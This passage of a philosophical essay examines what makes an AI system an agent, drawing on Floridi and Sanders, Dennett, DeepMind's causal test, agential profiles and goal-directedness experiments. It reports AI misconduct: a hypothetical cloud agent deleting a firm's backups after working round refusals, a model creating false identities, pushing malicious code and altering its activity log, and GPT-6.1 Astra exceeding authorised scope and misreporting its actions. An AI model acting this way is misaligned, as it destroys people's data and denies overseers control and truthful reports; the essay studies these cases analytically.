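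Floridi and Sanders add that people always judge agency at some "level of abstraction", the set of features they have chosen to observe. Their example is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position in the game and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. To play the machine's moves, someone draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, they remove the beads they drew. After a draw, they return each bead with one extra of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra. Menace stops losing after enough games.

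Whether Menace is an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is an agent. It isn't one at the level of a single game, where the observer sees no learning, or at the level of the boxes and manual, where the observer finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

A system can therefore stop counting as an agent when somebody looks inside it. Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency a matter of taste, because some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others. People who buy software usually can't read its code, so a level that hides the code is appropriate for them. But then a spam filter that learns is an agent for the customer and not for the programmer who wrote it, and the company could end its agency by publishing the code. This might support Holtgrave's view that people call AI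 an agent when they don't know how to use it. The problem is less pressing in practice for language models, because they consist of billions of numbers that are hard to interpret, and even their developers mostly find out what a model will do by running it.

The three criteria give an unexpected result when applied to a thermostat, a system that recommends videos, and the cloud agent.

| | Thermostat | Video recommender | Cloud agent |
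| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactive | Yes, it reads the temperature and switches the heating | Yes, it shows videos and records clicks | Yes, it sends commands and reads the results |
| Autonomous | No, it changes only when the temperature does | Yes, if it updates itself between visits | Yes, it can revise its plan with no new instruction |
| Adaptable | No | Yes, past clicks change how it picks videos | Yes to someone reading the log; no to someone who sees that the model stays fixed and only the text grows |

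The recommender passes more easily than the cloud agent because its rules change with experience, while the cloud agent runs a fixed model on a growing text. Yet the cloud agent, not the recommender, looks for another way when the provider refuses a command.

Floridi and Sanders don't include having a goal among their criteria. A thermostat fails the criteria even though it has a target of a sort, while a spam filter meets them because it learns. Floridi and Sanders considered adding a goal and thought it would make no difference to their argument, since programs can behave purposefully too. They left it out because a standard without goals also helps to analyse groups and organisations. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out the omission and adds a fourth condition, normativity, to cover goal-directed behaviour. The omission is serious for the cloud agent,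 which had a savings target.

Floridi and Sanders argued that an agent can be a moral agent without a mind. In their example, a camera in a hospital films two figures, each treating a patient. Both take in new information, vary their decisions and revise their methods, but one kills its patient and the other cures its patient. One figure is a machine, but viewers can't tell which. Floridi and Sanders concluded that both are moral agents, meaning sources of good or evil, though this doesn't make the machine responsible. The conclusion follows from their definition, but the film adds little support, because viewers may be unable to tell the two apart only because the camera doesn't record what distinguishes them.

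The Konstanz philosopher Maud van Lier raises a different objection in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, arguing that the account makes an earthquake an agent because it changes its surroundings just as a person does. This misreads Floridi and Sanders, who mention the earthquake to show that having effects is too low a standard and introduce the three criteria to exclude it. But van Lier's broader worry still holds. If spam filters, companies and people are all agents, we learn little about what to expect from something by calling it an agent.

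### Acting without intelligence

In 2004 Floridi and Sanders set aside the question of mental states. Floridi answered it a few months after ChatGPT's release, in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that language models act successfully but do not think, reason or understand, and concluded that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". In the past, anything that could act successfully had seemed to be an animal, a person or a spirit. A sea wave changes the beach but can't learn to do so more successfully, whereas ChatGPT improved through training that rewarded some answers over others.

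His evidence included both successes and failures. ChatGPT's summary of *The Divine Comedy* was better than a mediocre student's, but the program couldn't work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He also noted that such models struggled with simple mathematics. Now that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, the failures no longer support the claim that these systems lack intelligence. His remaining argument is about method. It holds that the models work on the form of a text and not on its meaning, whatever they achieve.

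Floridi has kept the conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an undated lecture notice from Moritz College of Law, describes his view of AI as a radically new kind of agency, without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. It adds that people should stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agent it is. These two positions are in tension, since denying that AI reasons takes a side in the debate. The 2004 method can't support the denial either, because an observer who chooses a level of abstraction that leaves out mental states can't then conclude that there are none.

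Whether Floridi's claim is true depends on what "intelligence" means. Striano suggests in *Can artificial agents act?* that it is probably a matter of definition whether solving problems is enough for intelligence or understanding is also needed. Floridi's claim is now false if solving problems is enough, and may be true if understanding is also needed, but then someone would have to say what understanding consists of. The cloud agent's model could probably have explained well why firms keep backups if asked, yet it deleted them anyway. It could have failed to understand, or failed to use what it understood, as people often do.

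The account of agency has loosened since 2004, when a system needed interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to count as an agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes Floridi as placing agency on a spectrum that starts at interactivity and reaches autonomy and adaptability only in more sophisticated systems. On this view, a thermostat would be a very simple agent rather than a non-agent.

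Wong (2025) objects that writers including Floridi assume that artificial systems can act and don't ask whether artificial agency is possible. This seems a little unfair to Floridi, who stated his criteria in detail. But Floridi stipulates what "agent" will mean, so his criteria can't show that machines do what philosophers of action meant when they called people agents. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) start from how living things maintain themselves and conclude that language models are not agents.

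### Products that firms run and adjust

AI systems are also commercial products, so it is odd to describe them as if they were a newly arrived species. OpenAI made ChatGPT more helpful by choosing which answers to reward and retraining it. Floridi himself mentions contractors in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour for labelling harmful text. *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (2025) draws attention to this hidden network of workers, companies and equipment. If learning makes ChatGPT an agent, unlike a wave, then much of that learning is other people's work.

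Menace is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Somebody has to move the beads by hand, but that person contributes nothing to the strategy and may not even know how to play, so it makes sense to say that the machine learned. Engineers at an AI company contribute much more, since they decide what counts as a good answer. But the people who train an apprentice electrician also decide what counts as good work, and the apprentice still wires the house. A company can change its model overnight in ways no employer could change an apprentice, which makes the model less independent of the company but doesn't mean that the model did nothing before the change.

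*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) used Floridi and Sanders's own method to challenge them on this point. From the designer's position, a program that works from a table of rules it can't modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. The paper then asked whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer fully responsible. The cloud agent doesn't fit either case well, because it can't modify its own model, but nobody at the developer wrote a rule about unread backups.

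Floridi and Sanders can accept that the company acts as well, because they count organisations as agents. But their theory gives no single account of how the backups were lost. At one level of abstraction the developer's product malfunctioned, at another the booking firm lost its data through its own procedures, and at a third the agent deleted the files. Each description may be accurate, so the theory, like Latour's, offers little help to a firm that wants to prevent another loss.

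van Lier drew a stronger conclusion from this dependence on people. A language model produces useful text only with someone who writes a good prompt, checks the answer and asks for corrections. The real agent is then the pair, in which the person supervises, and the pair isn't free of intelligence because the person understands what is going on. In 2023 this was a fair description of how people used chatbots. It fits the booking firm badly, because the manager wrote one sentence, went to a meeting, and supervised nothing.

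van Lier's own proposal handles that case better. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, van Lier defines an agent as something that things can be "up to". A hungry animal has to eat, but it settles when, by which route and how fast. Its habits make it roughly predictable, and it can still depart from them. van Lier left open whether language models meet this standard, asking for instance whether a model can choose not to respond. For the cloud agent there is at least something to be said on the positive side. The instruction and the login left several ways to cut the bill, including stopping short of the target and saying so. Nothing outside the agent settled which one it took and, unlike a roll of the dice, its choice served the target.

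### Profiles of agency

Several philosophers no longer try to draw a line between agents and everything else. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates a system on five scales: how much it pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A chess program plans further ahead than the cloud agent but can change only the position on a board. Once both have been rated, it seems pointless to ask which is more of an agent.

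Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* collects properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists and engineers have associated with agency and reduces them to eight. A system's ratings on these eight properties make up its "agential profile". Crook profiled a recommender trained to maximise the time people spend watching videos. The last column below rates the cloud agent on the same scales. Both sets of ratings are rough.

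| Dimension | What it measures | Recommender, according to Crook | Cloud agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt | Low to moderate | Moderate: it waits for a job, then starts each step itself |
| Goal-directedness | Reaching an outcome across varied conditions | High | High: it works round refusals |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on its own goals and reasons | Very low | Low: it revised its plan but never queried the target |
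| Structural coherence | Parts that work together | High | Fairly high: one model, with separate software around it |
| Embodiment | A body in an environment | Very low | Very low |
| Flexibility | Behaviour that suits the context | Moderate to high | High: it can handle accounts it has never seen |
| Learning | Behaviour that changes with experience | Fairly high | Low to moderate: it keeps notes, but its model doesn't change |
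| Temporal coherence | Earlier and later actions that fit together | Low to moderate | Moderate to high: one plan lasts the whole job |

Crook's recommender does nothing until a user appears and has no memory to carry an identity over time. The cloud agent is better at acting on its own and at maintaining an identity, but worse at learning. A single label for "modern AI systems" would hide this difference, which is a reason to use profiles instead.

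Crook used the idea to explain one kind of harm. A runner who meets a growling dog sees at once that the dog has aims of its own, and slows down or takes another path. People recognise agents by cues such as a body, movement and persistence over time. Other properties, such as learning quickly and pursuing goals effectively, help make an agent hard to deal with. In the past, agents with these properties usually showed the cues too. A recommender has many of the properties but few of the cues, so people are not wary when they use it.

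Crook then set four conditions under which the whole profile helps to explain a harm:

1. Someone suffers the harm by acting against their own considered goals while using the system.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising a score that depends on their doing so.
3. Without the system's agent-like properties, the harm would not have happened or would have been milder.
4. The same is true if the person had recognised the system as an agent.

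Compulsive video-watching meets the first three conditions fairly well. Many people say they spend longer on these platforms than they want to, the platforms earn money from their attention, and Crook cites a 2018 study by Hasan and colleagues which found that recommenders increase excessive use. Crook calls the fourth condition the most contentious. The evidence for it is that people judge a system differently when researchers describe it in different words. This is far from showing that people would watch less if they thought of the recommender as an agent.

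The lost backups are a harder case for this scheme. A fixed script that stopped idle servers would have left the backups alone, so the third condition holds. A manager who had thought of the agent as a zealous newcomer might have mentioned them, so the fourth may hold too. But the second fails, because the agent's own actions lowered the bill and its score didn't depend on the manager acting against anyone's goals. Crook's conditions suit systems that get results by influencing their users' habits. A theory of agents' risks also has to cover agents with their own logins, which can do damage without influencing anybody.

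Chatbots raise the opposite difficulty, since conversation is a strong cue. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that some AI systems are social agents, meaning that they respond to social norms and intervene in people's relationships. One example is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie that sold companionship at a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. Another is a Google assistant designed to attend meetings in a user's place. Each person who sends it saves an hour, but if everyone sends it, no meeting takes place. This harm falls on an institution, so someone asking the standard questions about consent and privacy would miss it.

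Symons and Abumusab object to what they call the threshold model, on which a system either meets a fixed set of conditions or isn't an agent at all. Philosophers usually draw those conditions from adult human beings and find that machines fail them, so they never consider cases like the meeting that nobody attends. Technology companies make the reverse mistake and deny that human agency is anything special. Studying separate aspects of agency avoids both mistakes and allows a system to have a lot of one kind of agency and very little of another. The cloud agent, for example, has almost no social agency until it starts emailing the engineers for permission.

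A shorter list may be more useful for governments and firms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change), goal complexity and generality, and think each calls for its own kind of oversight. In a later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, they present profiles based on these four properties as guidance for developers, policymakers and the public. The cloud agent had moderate autonomy, a fairly simple goal and a narrow job. Its efficacy was high because its login let it permanently destroy the only copies of something. The firm could have reduced that efficacy in a few minutes without changing the model.

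Autonomy is adjustable in much the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares many scales of autonomy, reports Feng and colleagues' argument that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability by deciding how much it involves the user. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes looking inside the model to measure how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal, and then setting legal ceilings on them. With a less rigid preference for hitting the target, the cloud agent might have stopped and reported that it had got halfway, even with full access to the account.

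### Fourie's eight types

A profile records how much of each property a system has. Fourie argues that it leaves out what type of agency the system exercises, and that the debate has focused too much on moral agency. Someone can have legal agency without meeting the demanding conditions for moral agency. Fourie sorts agency into eight combinations by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human.

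| Type | Example | Fourie's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who keeps a promise | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A company that sues a supplier | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that bears guilt for an atrocity | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
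| Collective, moral, non-human | A company with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal with standing in court, or possibly an AI system | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that is a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie doubts that any AI system fits the last row, but wants to leave open whether one could fit the row above it. The motivating case is a cybersecurity test of an unreleased Anthropic model, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on in August 2026. The model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several false identities, tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code, and altered the record of its earlier activity when someone challenged it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Fourie thinks it may be impossible to attribute some actions of this kind to any particular human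 decision.

The typology is right to separate the legal question from the moral one. Companies have been able to act in law for centuries while philosophers argued about whether they have intentions. But the difficulty of tracing an action to a person is at most a reason to want somebody else to answer for it, and can't show that the system that performed it is an agent. We can account for the deletion at the booking firm without the typology's controversial rows, because the firm is a conventional legal agent and gave the software access to the firm's own account.

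### A new category or no categories

Crook says that modern AI systems are neither traditional tools nor full agents, and that people may have to stop choosing between the two. This could mean adding a third category or doing without categories.

The scales count against adding a new category. Bacteria, industrial robots and thermostats all have agential profiles, with no obvious gap between one kind of thing and the next. A profile can also change quickly. If the booking firm removes the agent's permission to delete files, the agent's efficacy drops, but it would be strange if that change moved it into a different basic category. It is also unclear what the profile belongs to. *Position* (2025), a paper which urges people to stop treating language-model agents as normal agents, argues that these systems lack a stable identity and struggle to satisfy any criterion of agency. The same model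 may be running in many other firms with different tools and instructions, so it has no single rating for autonomy or efficacy. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a measurable property of an individual thing.

One reason to expect a new category, according to Crook, is that modern AI's profile has a distinctive shape that overlaps little with anything else. Crook's chart compares one AI system with a bacterium, a human being and an industrial robot, using what Crook describes as rough estimates. With so few comparisons, the distinctive shape is only a plausible guess. The cloud agent's profile also differs from the recommender's on several scales, so if shape alone makes a category, there may already be several new ones. Something can also be new and still be a tool. The steam engine was new without being a new kind of actor, and Vacura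 argued in 2025 that neural networks open a new stage in the history of tools.

A category with blurred edges is still useful if membership lets people predict something they care about. There is no exact point at which a child becomes an adult, for example, but the distinction helps people decide whom to leave in charge of a house. "Artificial actor" covers systems that rate highly on pursuing goals, adjusting to circumstances and keeping to a plan, whatever their ratings on the other scales. This gives a principled answer to the puzzle about permissions. An agent that loses the right to delete files has less power, but it stays in the category because it will still look for another way to lower the bill. A spam filter that learns from every message is not an artificial actor, because it doesn't rate highly on all three of the defining scales.

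This definition leaves out much of what people associate with agency, including understanding, responsibility and a life of one's own, but it still allows us to say "the agent deleted the backups".

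## How to tell an agent from a tool, and what tests of AI systems show

The definition of an artificial actor relies on the idea of pursuing a goal, which people often use loosely, as when they say that a river seeks the sea. If "the agent was trying to cut the bill" is the same kind of remark, "artificial actor" is only a figure of speech. So it matters whether agency is a fact about a system or just a convenient way of describing it. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered at least four standards for agency, which lead to different conclusions about the cloud agent.

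### Intentions that cause actions

According to the standard theory of action, an event is an action if someone's intention caused it in the right way, and the intention comes from that person's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson gave the theory its best-known modern defence in 1963. In his example, someone comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and warns a prowler that somebody is in. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions, even though the person meant to turn on the light but not to warn the prowler.

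The words "in the right way" are needed to exclude cases like another of Davidson's examples. A climber is holding a second man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose.

The light switch example seems to favour the tool view. The manager typed an instruction that had the unintended effect of deleting the backups, so the manager deleted them, just as the homeowner unintentionally warned the prowler by turning on the light. But this leaves open whether the agent also had an intention, and the standard theory doesn't settle that, because philosophers disagree about what intentions are. Functionalists think that a state is an intention if it arises from beliefs and goals and leads to suitable behaviour. *Transforming Agency* rejects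 functionalism but accepts that functionalists can comfortably call language models agents. For example, a person who reads that it will rain and knows what umbrellas are for will take an umbrella, and language models can make the same inference.

The cloud agent may well have had something that functioned as an intention. Its text may have contained a plan to remove the largest unread item, and that plan may have helped to produce the command. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its output, so an engineer would need to check by editing the plan and seeing whether the command changed. Philosophers who think that intentions require consciousness won't accept that either result settles whether the agent had one.

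### Dennett's intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from what its maker designed it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation. Few people can predict a chess program from its code, but anyone who knows chess can assume that it wants to win and expect it to move its queen out of danger. Dennett avoided the question of what goes on inside a system by holding that it has beliefs and desires if this third strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

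Dennett denied that this makes agency a matter of the observer's opinion, because whether a strategy predicts well doesn't depend on who is using it. Someone who refused to think of the chess program as wanting to win would miss a real pattern in its moves. A thermostat meets the standard only trivially, since "it thinks the room is too cold" predicts nothing more than "it switches on below 20 degrees" does.

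Unlike a toaster, the cloud agent is easier to predict if we think of it as having wants and beliefs. A manager who thought "it wants a lower bill, and nobody has told it that the backups matter" could have predicted the deletion, but nobody could have predicted it from the billions of numbers that make up the model.

A weakness of the stance is that it can apply to things that are useful by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. An observer could describe the rock as trying to stop the water, and predictions based on that description would never fail. They raise this objection against a formal version of the stance, which counts a system as an agent if naming a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. They argue that this version is flawed because it considers only what a system actually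 does.

### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, defined an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions came to have different effects. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price, provided it found out.

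Their own toy example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

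and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. So a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

The experimenters change the set-up and let the mouse learn over repeated trials. If they move the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, left becomes the better choice, again by 0.70 to 0.30. If they leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25, left is also better, because a mouse that aims left usually slides right. If they make both changes, right is better again. A mouse that learns the better choice each time is adapting to what its moves do. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would get just as much cheese in the original set-up, but it wouldn't adapt to any of the changes.

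A further experiment shows what the mouse is after by making its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on when the room fell below 20 degrees, and the cooler would stay on as the room got colder. If the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the thermostat alone isn't. They say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts while the finished program, which no longer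 changes, generally doesn't.

The test for the cloud agent could go as follows:

1. The firm decides what to track, namely whether the agent deletes the unread files and how large the next bill is.
2. It runs the agent many times on a copy of the account at the usual prices. Deleting the files saves $5,500 and brings the bill to $39,500.
3. It changes what deletion does. The price list that the agent reads now includes a charge of six months' storage, or $33,000, for deleting files early, so deletion would take the bill to $72,500.
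4. It runs the agent again and compares how often the files go.
5. It then tries a flat monthly fee, under which nothing the agent does affects the bill. If the agent still deletes the files, it was tidying up and not saving money.

The case is invented, but a current model would most likely notice the charge and leave the files alone. If so, the agent passes as deployed, with no retraining. Earlier training, over months and across many tasks, had produced a model that responds to price lists in general. The deployed system then adapts to this particular list in an afternoon. It can do this because people can describe a change to it in words. Kenton and colleagues say humans are easy to test for the same reason.

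The experiment shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on what deletion costs, which is what the firm wants to know. A sceptic could object that the model's numbers never changed, so the model is one fixed rule for turning text into more text, and the price list is only another input, as the temperature is for a thermostat. This describes the model correctly, but the same reasoning would make a person a fixed rule for getting from everything they have ever seen and heard to what they do next.

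The objection does show that the answer depends on how the experimenter describes the system, as Kenton and colleagues accept. If the firm tracked only the amount of storage in use and not the bill, the procedure would label low storage as the agent's goal. On this account, agency is relative to a choice of what to vary and measure, but once two people agree on that choice, the experiment can prove either of them wrong.

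The procedure also goes wrong when a human and a robot share a goal, a case somewhat like the booking firm's. It assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix, but van Lier, who thought the real agent was the person and model together, might consider it correct.

### Agents that maintain themselves

*Transforming Agency* takes three conditions for agency from enactivism, a school that explains minds by starting from living bodies. First, an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, and so mark itself off from its surroundings. Second, what counts as good or bad for it must follow from that self-maintenance. Third, it must be the source of what it does. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, for example, the patient isn't the source of the movement.

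A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because sugar lets it keep building itself, and it steers itself. Language models fail the first condition because people build and maintain them, and the second because people set their goals and decide what training rewards. They partly meet the third. A chatbot only responds to prompts, but a model that works from its own earlier output has some control over what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes.

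They don't rule out machine agency permanently, because they think self-sustaining habits can ground agency as well as metabolism can. But part of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that ChatGPT never recognises a mistake unless somebody prompts it, whereas current agents often find and fix their own errors partway through a job. They could answer that such an agent has nothing at stake, because whether it keeps running doesn't depend on the bill. This may matter a great deal to whether anyone can harm or wrong the agent, but it is much less useful for predicting what will happen to the backups. An agent that had to earn the money for its own servers would have something at stake and might still delete the backups.

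| Standard | Thermostat | Bacterium | Cloud agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard theory: an intention causes the behaviour | No | No | Yes, if whatever does the work of an intention is one |
| Intentional stance: talk of beliefs and desires predicts well | Trivially | Somewhat | Yes |
| Causal test: behaviour changes when its effects change | Only together with its designers | Mostly over generations, through evolution | Probably, if it can find out about the change |
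| Enactive standard: the system maintains itself and sets its own norms | No | Yes | No |

The bacterium and the cloud agent get nearly opposite results in the last two rows. If sugar became poisonous tomorrow, a bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, while the cloud agent can change what it does after reading one line of a price list. Yet only the bacterium has a life to lose. These standards pick out different properties, and people use "agent" for things that have either one. The stance and the causal test are more useful for deciding how to handle a system with a login, and experiments can show how well real systems meet them.

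### How fully models pursue a goal

Someone who fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

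A model that uses all of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but only with a noisy ruler. In a separate task, it only had to report the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors in this task to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the first. Suppose the model has four blocks, and its real towers average 16.2 cm while the simulated ones average 16.8 cm. A random pair averages 15 cm, so the real towers are 1.2 cm better than chance and the simulated ones 1.8 cm better. The model would score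 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

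The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, including one interrupted by random errors and stray passages from Wikipedia. This is some evidence that goal-directedness belongs to the model and isn't only in the observer's description. But the experiments measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained them to keep their answers short, so a model that skipped a measurement could have been pursuing brevity instead. The models are also old, and all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

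Another experiment seems to point the other way. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave agents control of a computer and set them tasks that they should have questioned or refused. One was to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, which is disk space that serves as extra memory. On average, the models showed an intention to go ahead anyway in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3%, and carried out the task in 38.9% of cases.

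The two results are compatible, because a model can be careless about gathering information and still be unlikely to stop. The cloud agent, for example, kept going until it reached its target but never checked what the unread files were.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares, one step at a time. It made more wrong moves in larger and more crowded mazes. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the finish, so it seemed to be responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

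The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, the model took the one with the key on it 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to recover information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. This evidence is closer to what the standard theory requires than behaviour alone, but a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

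### Long tasks and overstepped instructions

The length of the tasks that agents can finish alone is also evidence about agency, though less direct. Faisal put this length in November 2026 at about a working week of human effort. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into separate pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour problems is still a one-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. An agent doing this has to adjust to what its earlier steps turned up instead of following a fixed list, and such adjustment is part of what the causal test checks for.

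The exact figures should be read with some care. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human about half an hour are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking about two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Agents now finish tasks much longer than half an hour, so the small difference in difficulty below that length can't explain their recent gains.

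Knowing that an agent has a long time horizon also doesn't help much in predicting whose wishes it will follow. In tests and in ordinary use, models have sometimes acted against their operators' instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it strayed from what users had authorised. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects, although it was better at finishing difficult tasks without help.

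OpenAI had earlier reported progress on the same problem. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Overstepping therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with ability, which supports Everitt and colleagues' distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that oversteps may be pursuing the user's goal further than the user wanted, so overstepping doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own.

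### Playing a role or pursuing a goal

GPT-6.1 Astra might have had the goal of finishing its tasks, or it might have been playing a tireless engineer who doesn't stop to ask for permission, a character common in its training text. The second reading, in which the prompt and the training data supply the role, is close to Shalizi and Farrell's storybook account. *Transforming Agency* takes a similar view when it calls the output of language models "purpose-structured" but not purposeful. The models learned from text written by people who had purposes, so their output is structured like a plan.

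In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two co-authors compare how a person and a chatbot play twenty questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may claim to have chosen one when it hasn't. If the user has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

The two readings lead to different predictions about the cloud agent.

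| Experiment | If it mainly plays a role | If it mainly pursues a lower bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the prices and target, but retell the job as a scene from a thriller | It behaves differently | It behaves much the same |
| Keep the story, but add the deletion charge to a long price list | It deletes the files anyway | It leaves them alone |
| Block the usual savings and leave one that no manual describes | It repeats itself or gives up | It often finds the unusual one |
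| Find the internal activity that represents the target, and alter it | Little changes | Its steps change to suit the new target |

The evidence so far is mixed. The rotated mazes are evidence for a goal, as is agents' success on long tasks and open mathematical problems, for which no finished script existed. The useless key is evidence for a role, because characters in games and stories nearly always pick up the key. So is the behaviour of the agent in the Hugging Face attack that stopped, then rejoined when another agent sent it "GO". The last experiment in the table would probably be the most informative, but Arghal and colleagues did only the first half of it. They found the relevant activity but did not alter it.

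A role can also include a goal. If an agent playing a cost-cutter notices the deletion charge, changes its plan and finds a saving that nobody has written about, it seems to be doing everything that pursuing a lower bill requires. The role-play reading is more convincing as a claim that such a goal may last only as long as the role. This would make an agent easier to redirect than a determined employee, since one sentence might be enough, whether it came from the manager or from anyone who wrote a file the agent reads.

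## Whether structural accounts leave out the AI's own aims

An agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal that lasts only until its task ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 structural perspective left out such goals because the only agents in it were people. Many AI safety researchers start instead from what an AI system is trying to do. In this agent framing, the main danger is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In 2021, researchers discussing a story in which AI wipes out humanity disagreed online about whether the AI systems' aims or competition between companies had caused the disaster.

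### The production web

The story comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Scientists publish a method that lets software plan and use language well enough to run a company. Technology firms sell "management assistants" based on it, and managers find that the software can do almost all their work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, start to trade mostly with one another. One of them builds an assistant that can do engineering, and within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave on generous terms.

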